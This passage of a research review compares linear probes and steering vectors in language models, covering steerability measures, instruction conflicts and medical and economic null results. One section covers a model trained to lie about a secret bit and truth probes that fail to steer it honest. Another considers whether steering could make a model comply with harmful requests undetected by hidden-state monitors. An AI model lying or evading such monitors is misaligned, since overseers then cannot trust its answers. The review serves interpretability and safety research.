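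The highest layer in this sweep was seven eighths of the way up, so the final hidden state remains untested. A researcher could make the comparison there without generating any text, by using the stored states and U to compute each direction's effect on the odds of "I" against "Sure". The outcome is hard to predict from the middle-layer results, because later layers transform a push made in the middle layers before it reaches U. The experiments also did not cover harmfulness or refusal, and they measured steering effects on the probabilities of given answers and words, not on whole replies.

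Transferring directions between models gives separate evidence that a probe and a steering vector are different objects. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map M from model A's hidden states to model B's, and another from B's to A's. They multiplied steering vectors by M because a steering vector is a displacement. They multiplied probes by the transpose of the reverse map, so that each transferred probe gives B's states the scores that A's probe would give after mapping them back. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, while the transferred mean-difference steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the target's own.

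When treated as a displacement, Gemma's mean difference steered Llama and Qwen 62 to 81 percent as well as their own mean differences did, but it had almost no effect under the wrong rule, which treats it as a probe. Steering effects carried over less well, though this is weaker evidence that steering directions differ more between models than probing directions do, because the maps fit the texts about truth and sentiment worse than neutral text.

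### When instructions conflict

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found an even larger gap between separating and steering. They gave models contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt requiring JSON (a structured data format) and a user message asking for plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of these conflicts. The researchers fitted directions to the hidden states at the last prompt token, before any reply, to predict which instruction the model would follow. This is separability in sense (d), but the outcome concerns format or style.

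They call their best separator the "IID mass-mean" direction. Its formula is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), with 10⁻⁶ added to the diagonal of Σ, so it is a covariance-adjusted direction, close to Fisher's, and not the plain mean difference its name suggests. A plain mean difference that steered badly would contradict Sadeghi and Becker. At its best layer, the IID mass-mean direction had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for a logistic probe and 0.81 for the plain mean difference. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were phrased and which side each was on reached 0.80.

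For the steering test, they used four conflicts at layer 12 and counted how often coherent replies followed the system prompt.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Coherent replies that follow the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| "IID mass-mean" (best separator) | 15.6% |
| Logistic probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

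The best separator hardly steered, and it also caused refusals and repetition. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker, and the size of λ may explain why it failed so completely. They report that τ is about 0.01 in the same Llama model. If the variance was similar here, the λ of 10⁻⁶ used here is about 0.0001τ, which puts the direction even further from the mean difference than the smallest λ they tested. Their steering already had almost no effect on truthfulness when λ was below about 0.1τ.

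The two studies' results agree only about covariance-adjusted directions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues never steered with the plain mean difference, so their results don't show whether it would have worked better. Their successful vector was an average of logistic probes, which are filters too. Averaging may help because it keeps what the probes share and partly cancels what is specific to each. For example, if four probes each have a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction and their remaining components are perpendicular to one another, their average has a cosine of 0.76 with that direction.

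This can't be the whole explanation, because a single logistic probe trained on all four conflicts pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts with large displacements, which dominate the joint probe. Each conflict was tested with its two instructions assigned both ways, and even the average failed in two of the eight cases. It couldn't make the model obey a system prompt that required JSON when the user asked for plain text, although it worked when the two instructions were swapped.

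### One direction for both jobs

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on a much wider range of concepts, with 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They gave most methods 144 labeled examples per concept and tested each resulting direction both as a detector and as a steering vector. Another language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so if the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, a reply that mentioned the bridge but ignored the instruction scored zero.

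In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, prompting steered better than every method that changes hidden states or weights, and finetuning came second. Sadeghi and Becker summarise the benchmark as showing that trained probes and mean differences can detect a concept equally well but have different effects as steering vectors. This supports their main point but conflicts with their finding that the mean difference is a weak probe, because Wu and colleagues rank mean differences among the best detectors.

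Differences in the data may explain the conflict. In the AxBench training sets, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contain a concept, while the model under study wrote those without it. The class averages may therefore be far apart partly because the two models write differently. However, the evaluation set includes harder negative examples, also written by GPT-4o mini, that use related words in another sense. AxBench also uses the highest score of any token, while Sadeghi and Becker use the score of the last token. When they tried the highest score with their own directions, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

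The benchmark also shows that one direction can work reasonably well for both detection and steering. For a method called ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues trained a single vector to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. ReFT-r1 was competitive at detection, and it was the only single-direction steering method that came close to prompting and finetuning. We have no comparable reason to expect a direction optimised only for separation to steer well.

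In the same comparison, sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to break hidden states into features, did worse than mean differences at both tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison between probes and mean differences.

### The parts of a direction that affect the output

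Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements "True" or "False", and took its hidden states at layer 20. Their direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then removed sets of 16 features from the hidden states and recorded how often the answer flipped.

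| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the truth score |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 features that contribute most to the truth score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features that rank high on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| The 16 features most aligned with the direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| The 16 features with the largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

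The gradient measures how strongly the difference between the "True" and "False" logits responds to a small change in a feature. Removing the entire truth direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the direction affects the output. The features most closely aligned with it account for only about a third of that effect. In a similar run with 54 features that ranked high on both alignment and gradient, 27 percent of answers flipped.

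A feature's contribution to the truth score is its activation multiplied by its alignment. Ranking by alignment alone can therefore give a high rank to features that are hardly ever active. Assuming that a channel with a large weight contains a strong signal is a similar mistake. The features that contributed most to the score also flipped the most answers, so the table supports a less sharp split between decoding and causing than the paper's title suggests.

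Tiwari and colleagues also fitted the truth direction differently from a typical probe, by predicting the hidden state from whether the statement was true and whether it was negated, instead of predicting truth from the hidden state. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the result is a pattern, so the strong effect of removing it doesn't show that removing a covariance-adjusted probe would work as well. Removing features also didn't make the model more honest. In one test with 16 features that ranked high on both measures, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

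### Detecting with one direction and pushing with another

If probing and steering favour different directions, a method can use one direction to decide which states to change and another to change them. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with a third concept, "unknown", steering the three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. The model already declined to answer most questions in the positive class, so this concept is closer to refusal than truthfulness or sentiment is.

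Abstention also showed the least difference between the two kinds of direction. On questions where the model was wrong and gave inconsistent answers, steering with the best probe increased abstentions about as much as steering with the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and 73 percent as much in Llama. One reason is that cross-validation selected probes between 3τ and 32τ, which are closer to the mean difference. Refusal directions might behave similarly, in which case choosing the wrong direction would weaken steering less than the truthfulness results suggest.

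The combined method steered along the mean difference only when the probe flagged a question. Each cell below gives the percentage-point increase in abstention, first on inconsistent wrong answers, where abstaining is an improvement, and then on questions the model had answered correctly.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every question | 44 / 7.5 | 30 / 3.0 | 18 / 0.8 |
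| Steer only flagged questions | 29 / 2.5 | 25 / 0.8 | 17 / 0.6 |
| Steer every question more weakly, at the same cost | 25 / 2.5 | 12 / 0.8 | 15 / 0.6 |

For the same number of correct answers lost, steering only the flagged questions produced more useful abstentions in all three models. The improvement was clear in Qwen but less certain in Gemma, which lost only four or five correct answers. A simpler trigger, which flagged questions when the model's first-token probabilities were spread over many tokens, worked better than the probe in Llama and slightly worse in Qwen. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving confident answers alone, which a method can do without a boundary between hidden states.

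## Whether separability predicts how well steering works

The direction that best separates two classes often steers badly, but separability could still help researchers predict whether steering will work. Before generating any text, they can measure how far apart the classes are along the mean difference they plan to steer with. A prediction would be useful because results vary greatly between behaviours. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, and some behaviours responded strongly while others hardly responded at all. The datasets ranked similarly for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so success seems to depend more on the behaviour and the texts that represent it than on the model.

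### How researchers score steerability

Each prompt in these datasets offers two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. In the dataset on short-sightedness, for example, the model can choose 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Tan and colleagues steer with the mean difference between hidden states at the wanted and unwanted answer tokens. They randomise which answer is A and which is B so that the steering vector doesn't simply encode a letter.

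They then add λ times this vector at the last token of new prompts and compute the logit gap m, the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one. They do this for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5, average m over the prompts at each value, and fit a straight line. Steerability is the slope of this line, which for these seven values is

s = Σ λ m̄(λ) / 7

where m̄(λ) is the average gap. A slope of 1.4 means that adding one full mean difference raises the average gap by about 1.4, which for a single prompt would multiply the odds of the wanted answer by about four.

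*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) objects that a slope over this range doesn't distinguish the largest effect a vector can have from the strength needed to reach it. For example, two vectors that each raise the gap by 1 per unit of λ have the same slope between −1.5 and 1.5, even if one's effect levels off at 2 and the other's at 10. The paper doesn't claim that this undermines Tan and colleagues' conclusions, because they repeated the analysis with other ranges of λ and found much the same trends.

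### Signal-to-noise ratio across six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether separation measures predict this slope. They used six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 datasets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They computed the steering vector and the separation measures from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. Each combination of dataset and layer was one data point.

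Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at r = 0.76, so a straight line accounts for about 58 percent of the variance. The table compares the ratio with three other measures, including the intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many dimensions the differences between paired states fill.

| Measure | Correlation within each model | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
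|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The ratio's rank correlation is 0.72 after controlling for layer, which compares datasets at the same layer and is relevant to choosing what to steer. It is only 0.56 after controlling for dataset, which compares layers within a dataset and is relevant to choosing where to steer. The ratio does well in both cases, but it is a less reliable guide to the best layer than the 0.74 suggests.

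Manifold capacity comes closest to measuring whether any hyperplane separates the classes. It predicts steerability less well than the two measures based on the mean difference, as we would expect if separation matters mainly along the steering direction.

On the seven safety datasets alone, every correlation but one is higher than on all 38. The exception is manifold capacity in Gemma 12B, which falls from 0.76 to 0.64:

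| Measure | Qwen 14B | Qwen 4B | Gemma 12B | Gemma 4B | Llama 8B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Mean alignment | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

These figures do not control for layer. Seven datasets at 32 layers give 224 data points for Llama 3.1 8B, but points from neighbouring layers on the same dataset are nearly identical. If separability and steering are both poor in early layers on every dataset, that alone would produce a high correlation.

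In these datasets, safety is also defined narrowly, as choosing the correct answer to questions from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of topics such as physical health, privacy and illegal activities. Steering towards the correct answers makes the model more likely to pick the safer of two statements. The results don't show whether the ratio predicts how well steering makes a model refuse to write a scam message.

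Some of the correlation may also come from how researchers score steerability. The ratio's numerator is the squared length of the mean difference, and the size of the push at each λ is proportional to that length. Even if every behaviour responded equally to each unit of push, datasets with a longer mean difference would have steeper slopes. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator alone on the personality datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, it correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72, not far below the full ratio's 0.58 to 0.81. In the two Llama models, the numerator's correlations were −0.03 and 0.12, while the ratio's were 0.70 and 0.65.

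Length therefore can't be the whole explanation. Hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, and each layer normalises its input, so the effect of adding a steering vector depends on its length relative to the hidden state's. The ratio's denominator may help predict this effect because it partly measures the scale of the hidden states. Comparing datasets at a single layer, with all steering vectors scaled to the same length, would show how much of the ratio's predictive power remains.

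### What the synthetic test explains

Bhattarai and Alhanai also looked for a reason why the ratio predicts steerability. They built artificial hidden states in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour:

x = αv₀ + Σ βᵢvᵢ

Here v₀ is the true direction, and α is higher on average in the wanted class. The other vᵢ are the directions of irrelevant features, and a random few of these features are active in each state. The researchers computed the mean difference from 400 pairs of states and measured its cosine with v₀. Across 6,000 runs, they varied the gap between the classes, the number of active features and how much the features' directions overlap.

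The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine, −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with the overlap. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this as evidence that the ratio predicts steerability because it indicates how well the mean difference recovers the true direction.

In this set-up, however, the link is close to a matter of arithmetic. The irrelevant features have the same distribution in both classes, so with unlimited data the mean difference would point exactly along v₀. It misses v₀ only because of sampling error, whose squared length is about the total within-class variance divided by the number of pairs, n. This gives

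cosine² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × signal-to-noise ratio)

In the experiment, 400 pairs give a cosine of about 0.71 at a ratio of 0.005 and 0.95 at a ratio of 0.025, which confirms that noisy averages need more data.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain why most real behaviours are hard to steer. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 of these multiple-choice datasets from different numbers of pairs. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. A vector this stable can still point in the wrong direction, for instance if the wanted answers are also more polite than the unwanted ones. The synthetic states were constructed so that this kind of error can't occur.

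### Separation along the steering direction

Braun's main experiments add a steering vector, computed from 250 pairs, at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and test it on 500 prompts per dataset. For each dataset, the thesis measures directional agreement (another name for mean alignment) and d' along the mean difference. Both had significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering. Datasets with higher values also had fewer prompts on which steering moved the logit gap the wrong way.

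The second correlation is useful because the steering vector's length can't easily explain it. Differences between paired states that point in conflicting directions cancel in the average, which shortens the vector. A typical difference is about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, so at λ = 1 poorly steerable datasets tend to get a smaller push. But for small pushes, doubling the vector's length doubles the effect without changing its sign.

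Separation along the mean difference is a stronger condition than linear separability. In the least steerable datasets, the two classes overlapped along the mean difference, but a logistic probe separated them with hardly any overlap. The probe's success isn't informative, since Braun fitted it to 1,000 states in 4,096 dimensions, where by Cover's count a hyperplane could separate almost any labeling. The existence of a separating hyperplane therefore can't predict how well steering works, because one would exist for all the datasets.

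Braun concludes that separation predicts reliability no matter which linear projection is used to measure it. The results for Fisher's direction don't support such a general claim, because d' along that direction did not correlate significantly with d' along the mean difference.

The following two small datasets are both perfectly separable, but their signal-to-noise ratios differ tenfold:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
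|---|---|---|
| Wanted | (−1, 2) and (1, 2) | (−3, 1) and (3, 3) |
| Unwanted | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | (−3, −1) and (3, 1) |
| Separating line | y = 1 | y = x/3 + 1 |
| Mean difference | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2 | 0.2 |
| d' along the mean difference | infinite | 2 |

In the second dataset, the wanted point (−3, 1) and the unwanted point (3, 1) are at the same height, so separating the classes requires a tilted line rather than a threshold along the mean difference.

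The steering vector is the same in both datasets. If the logit gap were a linear function of these coordinates, adding (0, 2) would raise it by the same amount everywhere, and both datasets would have equal steerability despite the tenfold difference. The spread within the classes can affect steerability only if the later layers respond differently when the same vector is added at different points. The correlation between the ratio and steerability is therefore an empirical fact about real models and datasets and doesn't follow from the geometry.

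### Prompts that move the wrong way

A dataset's steerability is the average of the slopes for its prompts, so it can be positive even when steering fails on many of them. If two thirds of the prompts have a slope of 2 and one third have a slope of −1, the dataset's steerability is 1, the same as if every prompt had a slope of 1.

Real datasets contain many such prompts. Braun tried seven ways of prompting the model when collecting the states, and steering lowered the wanted answer's logit gap on 29 to 43 percent of test prompts, depending on the method. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent. A vector with no consistent effect would score about 50 percent. Even for the six most steerable datasets together, the share was between 9.5 and 22.5 percent. (A prompt counts as moving the wrong way even if the gap only shrinks from 6 to 5 and the model still gives the wanted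 answer.)

The answer format causes part of the variation. Tan and colleagues found that a vector often works better when the wanted answer is one particular letter, or when it is "Yes" instead of "No", even though their training data were balanced. Suppose a vector raises the gap by 0.5 by promoting the behaviour, but also raises A relative to B by 1. The gap then grows by 1.5 on prompts where the wanted answer is A and shrinks by 0.5 where it is B. The average effect is positive, but steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the prompts. Prompts in several datasets do form two such clusters, though in many datasets the answer format leaves most of the variation unexplained.

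This also limits what we can learn from the studies about the final hidden state. If we ignore normalisation, adding a fixed vector there changes the logit of A minus the logit of B by the same amount on every prompt. Since the wanted letter is A on half the prompts and B on the other half, the effects cancel and steerability is zero, however well the vector separates the classes. A vector can succeed on this test only if it is added early enough for later layers to turn "the answer that shows the behaviour" into the right letter. Steering towards refusal avoids this problem, because "I" can be the wanted token on every harmful prompt.

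### Raising agreement without improving steering

If directional agreement caused good steering, training texts with higher agreement should give better vectors. Braun's seven prompting methods can test this. Some of them add an instruction before each question, telling the model to answer as someone who has or lacks the trait, and record the model's state before it answers. These instructions made the differences between paired states agree much more closely. Vectors computed from only ten pairs were very similar to the full-data vector, even for behaviours that are hard to steer.

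Steering didn't become more reliable. No prompting method clearly outperformed the others, and datasets that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard with all. A likely reason is that every pair in a dataset contains the same two instructions, so much of each difference reflects those instructions. High agreement is then easy to get and doesn't measure how well the model represents the behaviour. Agreement is more useful for comparing datasets built in the same way.

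Braun takes the persistent differences between datasets as evidence that some behaviours need more than a fixed vector, because the model doesn't represent them along a single direction. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't show a more flexible method succeeding where the fixed vector fails. All test prompts also used the original multiple-choice format, which, as Braun acknowledges, may have favoured vectors from training prompts in that format. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect the findings to hold for other methods that add a fixed vector, but are unsure about methods that also multiply the state by a matrix.

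### From datasets to single prompts

A separation measure gives one number for a whole dataset, so it can't identify which prompts steering will fail on. Those prompts can also change with the method used to produce the steering vector. When Braun compared vectors from different prompting methods, their average effects on the 36 datasets often correlated above 0.8, but their effects on individual prompts correlated much less, and for some pairs of methods negatively. For safety, failures on individual prompts matter more than the average effect, because an attacker can keep trying prompts until steering fails on one.

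All these results also depend on the logits of answer tokens. Tan and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which multiple-choice results generally matched the model's behaviour in free text, and replies that began with A or B usually continued consistently. But Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that they didn't test fluency, so stronger separation could accompany both better steerability and worse text. A model steered away from scams might choose the honest option in a multiple-choice question and still write a message asking someone for their PIN.

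Steerability can also change with the prompt. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied steering vectors from the original prompts. Steerability with and without the instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so a behaviour that is easy to steer in one setting is usually easy to steer in the other. The vectors transferred less well when the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, but this relationship was weak. Jailbreaks are designed to change unsteered behaviour, and none of these studies tests whether separation on ordinary prompts predicts how well steering works against jailbreaks.

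## Cases where a readable state does not respond to steering, and the reverse

Datasets whose classes separate clearly along the mean difference tend to be easier to steer, but there are exceptions. Sometimes steering barely changes the behaviour even though a probe reads the state well, or it works even though researchers can't find the answer in the hidden states. Most of the known examples come from medicine, economics or word games, so whether they apply to safety depends on how similar the tasks are.

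### Wrong answers that steering does not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's mistakes on medical exam questions. The model answered each training question ten times, reasoning step by step. If at least six answers were right, Liu called the wrong ones "overthinking". Since the model can usually answer these questions, a small change to its hidden states might seem enough to correct the wrong answers.

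A linear probe on the last token of the finished reasoning distinguished overthinking from other errors with an AUROC of only 0.67. Its accuracy was 71.6 percent, but always guessing "other error" would give 66.7 percent. (The abstract gives 71.6 percent as the balanced accuracy, but the results section gives 62.3 percent.) A probe that separated overthinking errors from correct answers did better, at 81.5 percent.

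Liu steered with mean differences, probe weights, vectors from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions, and also steered at several layers at once. None of the 29 configurations reliably raised accuracy on the test set of 1,273 questions. The main mean-difference method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4, which rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Liu calculates that if the true gain were 2.5 points, the probability of getting 29 results near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. But the configurations share the same questions and many similar vectors, so they aren't 29 independent tests.

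In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers. Steering along the average direction from wrong answers to right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Deleting the overthinking direction from the hidden states corrected 131 answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Deleting random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average.

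This result would carry over to safety only if unsafe behaviour developed over many tokens, as a reasoning error does. That could happen when an agent's plan turns harmful halfway through a long task. It is less likely for refusal, which often depends on the first few tokens.

### Null results that depend on the measurement

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied an effect from behavioural economics in which people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled. They computed the mean difference at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B between prompts that describe settled outcomes and matched prompts that describe open ones. The settled prompt scored higher along this direction in 75 to 93 percent of held-out pairs, depending on the set.

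They then added the direction at the last token and asked the model for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating of 1 to 5. The median change was zero at all five strengths. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the steering was positive or negative, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over the wager.

The settled and open prompts used for steering differ by about 137 units along the direction, so the strongest push, 150 units, was enough to cover the gap. The only negative push was 50 units, about a third of the gap. A push that is too weak would have no visible effect in either direction. This counts against Walsh and Barkett's argument that weak steering can't explain the null result because the negative push should then at least have reversed the effect.

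In their positive control, the model had to label each scenario "realized" or "paper". Changing the steering strength from −100 to +100 raised the share labelled "realized" from 12 to 20 percent. However, the labels were only 52 percent accurate without steering, so the model could barely draw the distinction when asked directly. The published analysis of wording and wagers pools 25 models, so it doesn't show whether the wording changes Gemma's own wagers. If it doesn't change them, there is no effect for steering to strengthen. A similar case in safety would be a model whose states record that a harm is irreversible but whose reply doesn't depend on it, much as some models answer prompts that their states mark as harmful.

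Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, checked more carefully whether the measurement could have detected an effect. The study concerns empathy in written replies to people in distress and treats warmth and understanding as separate qualities. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mean differences separated held-out examples with high and low levels of each quality by 1.3 to 2.3 within-class standard deviations.

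Steering towards warmth raised a classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. These gains are 26, 8 and 4 percent of the difference in score between each model's ordinary replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Steering towards understanding had no measurable effect in any model.

Before accepting the second result, Jisun gave the classifier 16 hand-written pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed. The classifier couldn't reliably tell them apart (p = 0.16), so the paper calls the effect of steering on understanding "unmeasurable" rather than zero. In a calibration test, six volunteers did not identify the warmer reply much more often than chance, so it is unclear whether readers would notice the gain in warmth.

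Deleting the understanding direction in Gemma lowered the classifier's score from 0.31 to 0.11. This drop is about as large as the difference in score between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Replies also shrank from 100 to 66 words, but the drop in score remained after adjusting for length. Removing a direction can therefore change the output even if adding more of it has no visible effect.

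Safety evaluations that classify replies only as refusals or compliance could miss steering that makes harmful instructions less detailed. Before concluding that such steering fails, a researcher would have to show that the measure can distinguish more harmful instructions from less harmful ones.

### The better truth probe steers less

Of these studies, Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*, is the most closely related to safety because it examines deception. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Each trial uses a new code that assigns one letter to 0 and another to 1, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the same letter.

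With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials can't distinguish them. Jayabahu tested such a probe on a Gemma 2 9B model trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for the true bit on rival trials was 0.006, so it ranked those trials almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000, but it had twice as many training examples and may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt.

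Steering along the more accurate probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the steering vector was 1.35 times the median length of a hidden state. Jayabahu also steered an ordinary Gemma model, which had only been instructed to lie and sometimes told the truth. At layer 32, on trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37 to 52 percent when steering along the accurate probe's direction, and from 16 to 93 percent when steering along the ally-trained probe's direction.

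The difference between the two directions depends on the layer:

| Layer (of 42) | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.773 | 0.603 | 0.540 |
| Which steers more | neither | neither | ally-trained | ally-trained | neither has much effect |

The ally-trained probe may follow the answer the model is about to give, which would explain why its direction has more influence. Jayabahu doesn't consider this proven, because other mechanisms could produce the same bias in the answers.

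Both directions distinguish 1 from 0, not honest answers from dishonest ones, so steering the same way on every trial can't favour the truth for both values. At layer 24, strong steering along either direction made the model answer 1 to every rival or 0 to every rival, depending on the sign, so it told the truth only when that answer happened to be correct. If a model always lies, it is also unclear which sign would make it truthful. Steering that made it treat a 1 as a 0 would lead it to report the opposite, 1, which is the truthful answer.

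The game is also much simpler than most deception, because the prompt states the truth and the answer is one letter. For the result to carry over, the probe would have to recover facts that the model worked out itself, and the lie would have to extend over more than one token.

### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found more cases where steering works but the state is not readable than cases where the state is readable but steering fails. Nadaf had expected the opposite. The study uses 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, and six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The steering vectors, called function vectors, are the mean differences between the last-token states of prompts with worked examples and prompts without them.

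To read the answer from an unsteered state, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and U to the hidden state at every layer. A task counts as readable if the right token is among the ten highest-scoring ones in more than 10 percent of cases at the best layer. It counts as steerable if average accuracy with steering is above 10 percent. These are the results for the 72 combinations of task and model:

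| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering produced the right capital up to 88 percent of the time, while the lens found it in at most 5.6 percent of cases. Steering generally worked best in early layers, and readable answers appeared about 20 layers later. This fits the idea that the vector starts a computation that later layers carry out.

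The comparison is less informative about hidden states than it seems, because its two measures use different criteria. A steered answer is correct if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens measure counts only the expected first token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. After successful steering in Llama, the lens reading for capitals did not exceed 7.8 percent at any layer. The last layer's reading would have been high if the steered model had usually started with the expected token, so many of the correct answers probably began with some other token.

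Nadaf also trained small neural networks to predict the answers, with controls trained on shuffled labels. The networks found the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five involve the colours of objects, and there the controls had the right colour in their top ten at least 88 percent of the time, because a few common colours cover most objects. That left almost no room for a real signal to stand out, so these three failures are not good evidence that the answer is unreadable.

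The result would matter for safety only if a vector could make a model comply with harmful requests while a monitor trained on hidden states failed to detect the steering. A lens failing to recover the capital of France doesn't establish this, but it suggests that developers shouldn't rely on U alone to detect steering.

### By-products, overlap and context

A probe can read a signal that later layers do not use. The medical results partly fit this explanation. A probe detected overthinking with a balanced accuracy of 54.4 percent at the end of the prompt and 62.3 percent at the end of the reasoning, so part of the signal appears while the model reasons and may be a result of the mistake. Liu also found that the logit lens separated overthinking from correct answers with 58.6 percent accuracy, far below the probe's 81.5 percent, so much of what the probe reads is not aligned with the output.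 But deleting the signal did harm, which suggests that later layers use at least some of it.

Liu prefers the explanation that the signal is entangled with the computation, meaning that the model uses the same directions to reason about the question. The evidence is a "specificity ratio", the share of a vector's squared length at right angles to the average direction from wrong answers to right ones. It is 0.12 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal, which did respond to steering. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.9998, and there is no reason to expect it to steer anything, so a high ratio can't be sufficient for steering to work. Liu also acknowledges that deleting the direction may have done damage simply because correct reasoning requires it.

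A fixed vector can also fail because different states need different corrections, as in the secret-bit game. For the medical questions, Liu trained a small neural network that computes a separate push for each state. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This supports the explanation only weakly, because the p-value doesn't account for the many other methods Liu tried. The network also moved the overthinking states about halfway to the average correct state. If the distance between the two groups mostly reflected whether the reasoning was right, one would expect a larger gain.

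### The wrong strength or layer

Steering that works at one layer can fail at another. In the secret-bit game, strong pushes controlled the instructed model's answers completely at layer 24 and had almost no effect at layer 40. One reason may be that a push at layer 40 comes too late for the remaining layers to turn it into the right letter, as with the randomised A and B answers in multiple-choice tests. Similarly, steering Llama towards warmth had no effect at layer 5 and a small one at layer 10. Walsh and Barkett tried only layer 18, so their result may not hold at other layers.

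The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In a Qwen 2.5 14B model trained to lie, steering along the accurate truth probe's direction had no effect when the steering vector was about as long as the hidden state. Doubling the vector's length raised truthful answers to 57 percent on trials where the bit was 1. Weak steering can't explain the medical results, though, because steering changed so many answers there.

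### States that no prompt produces

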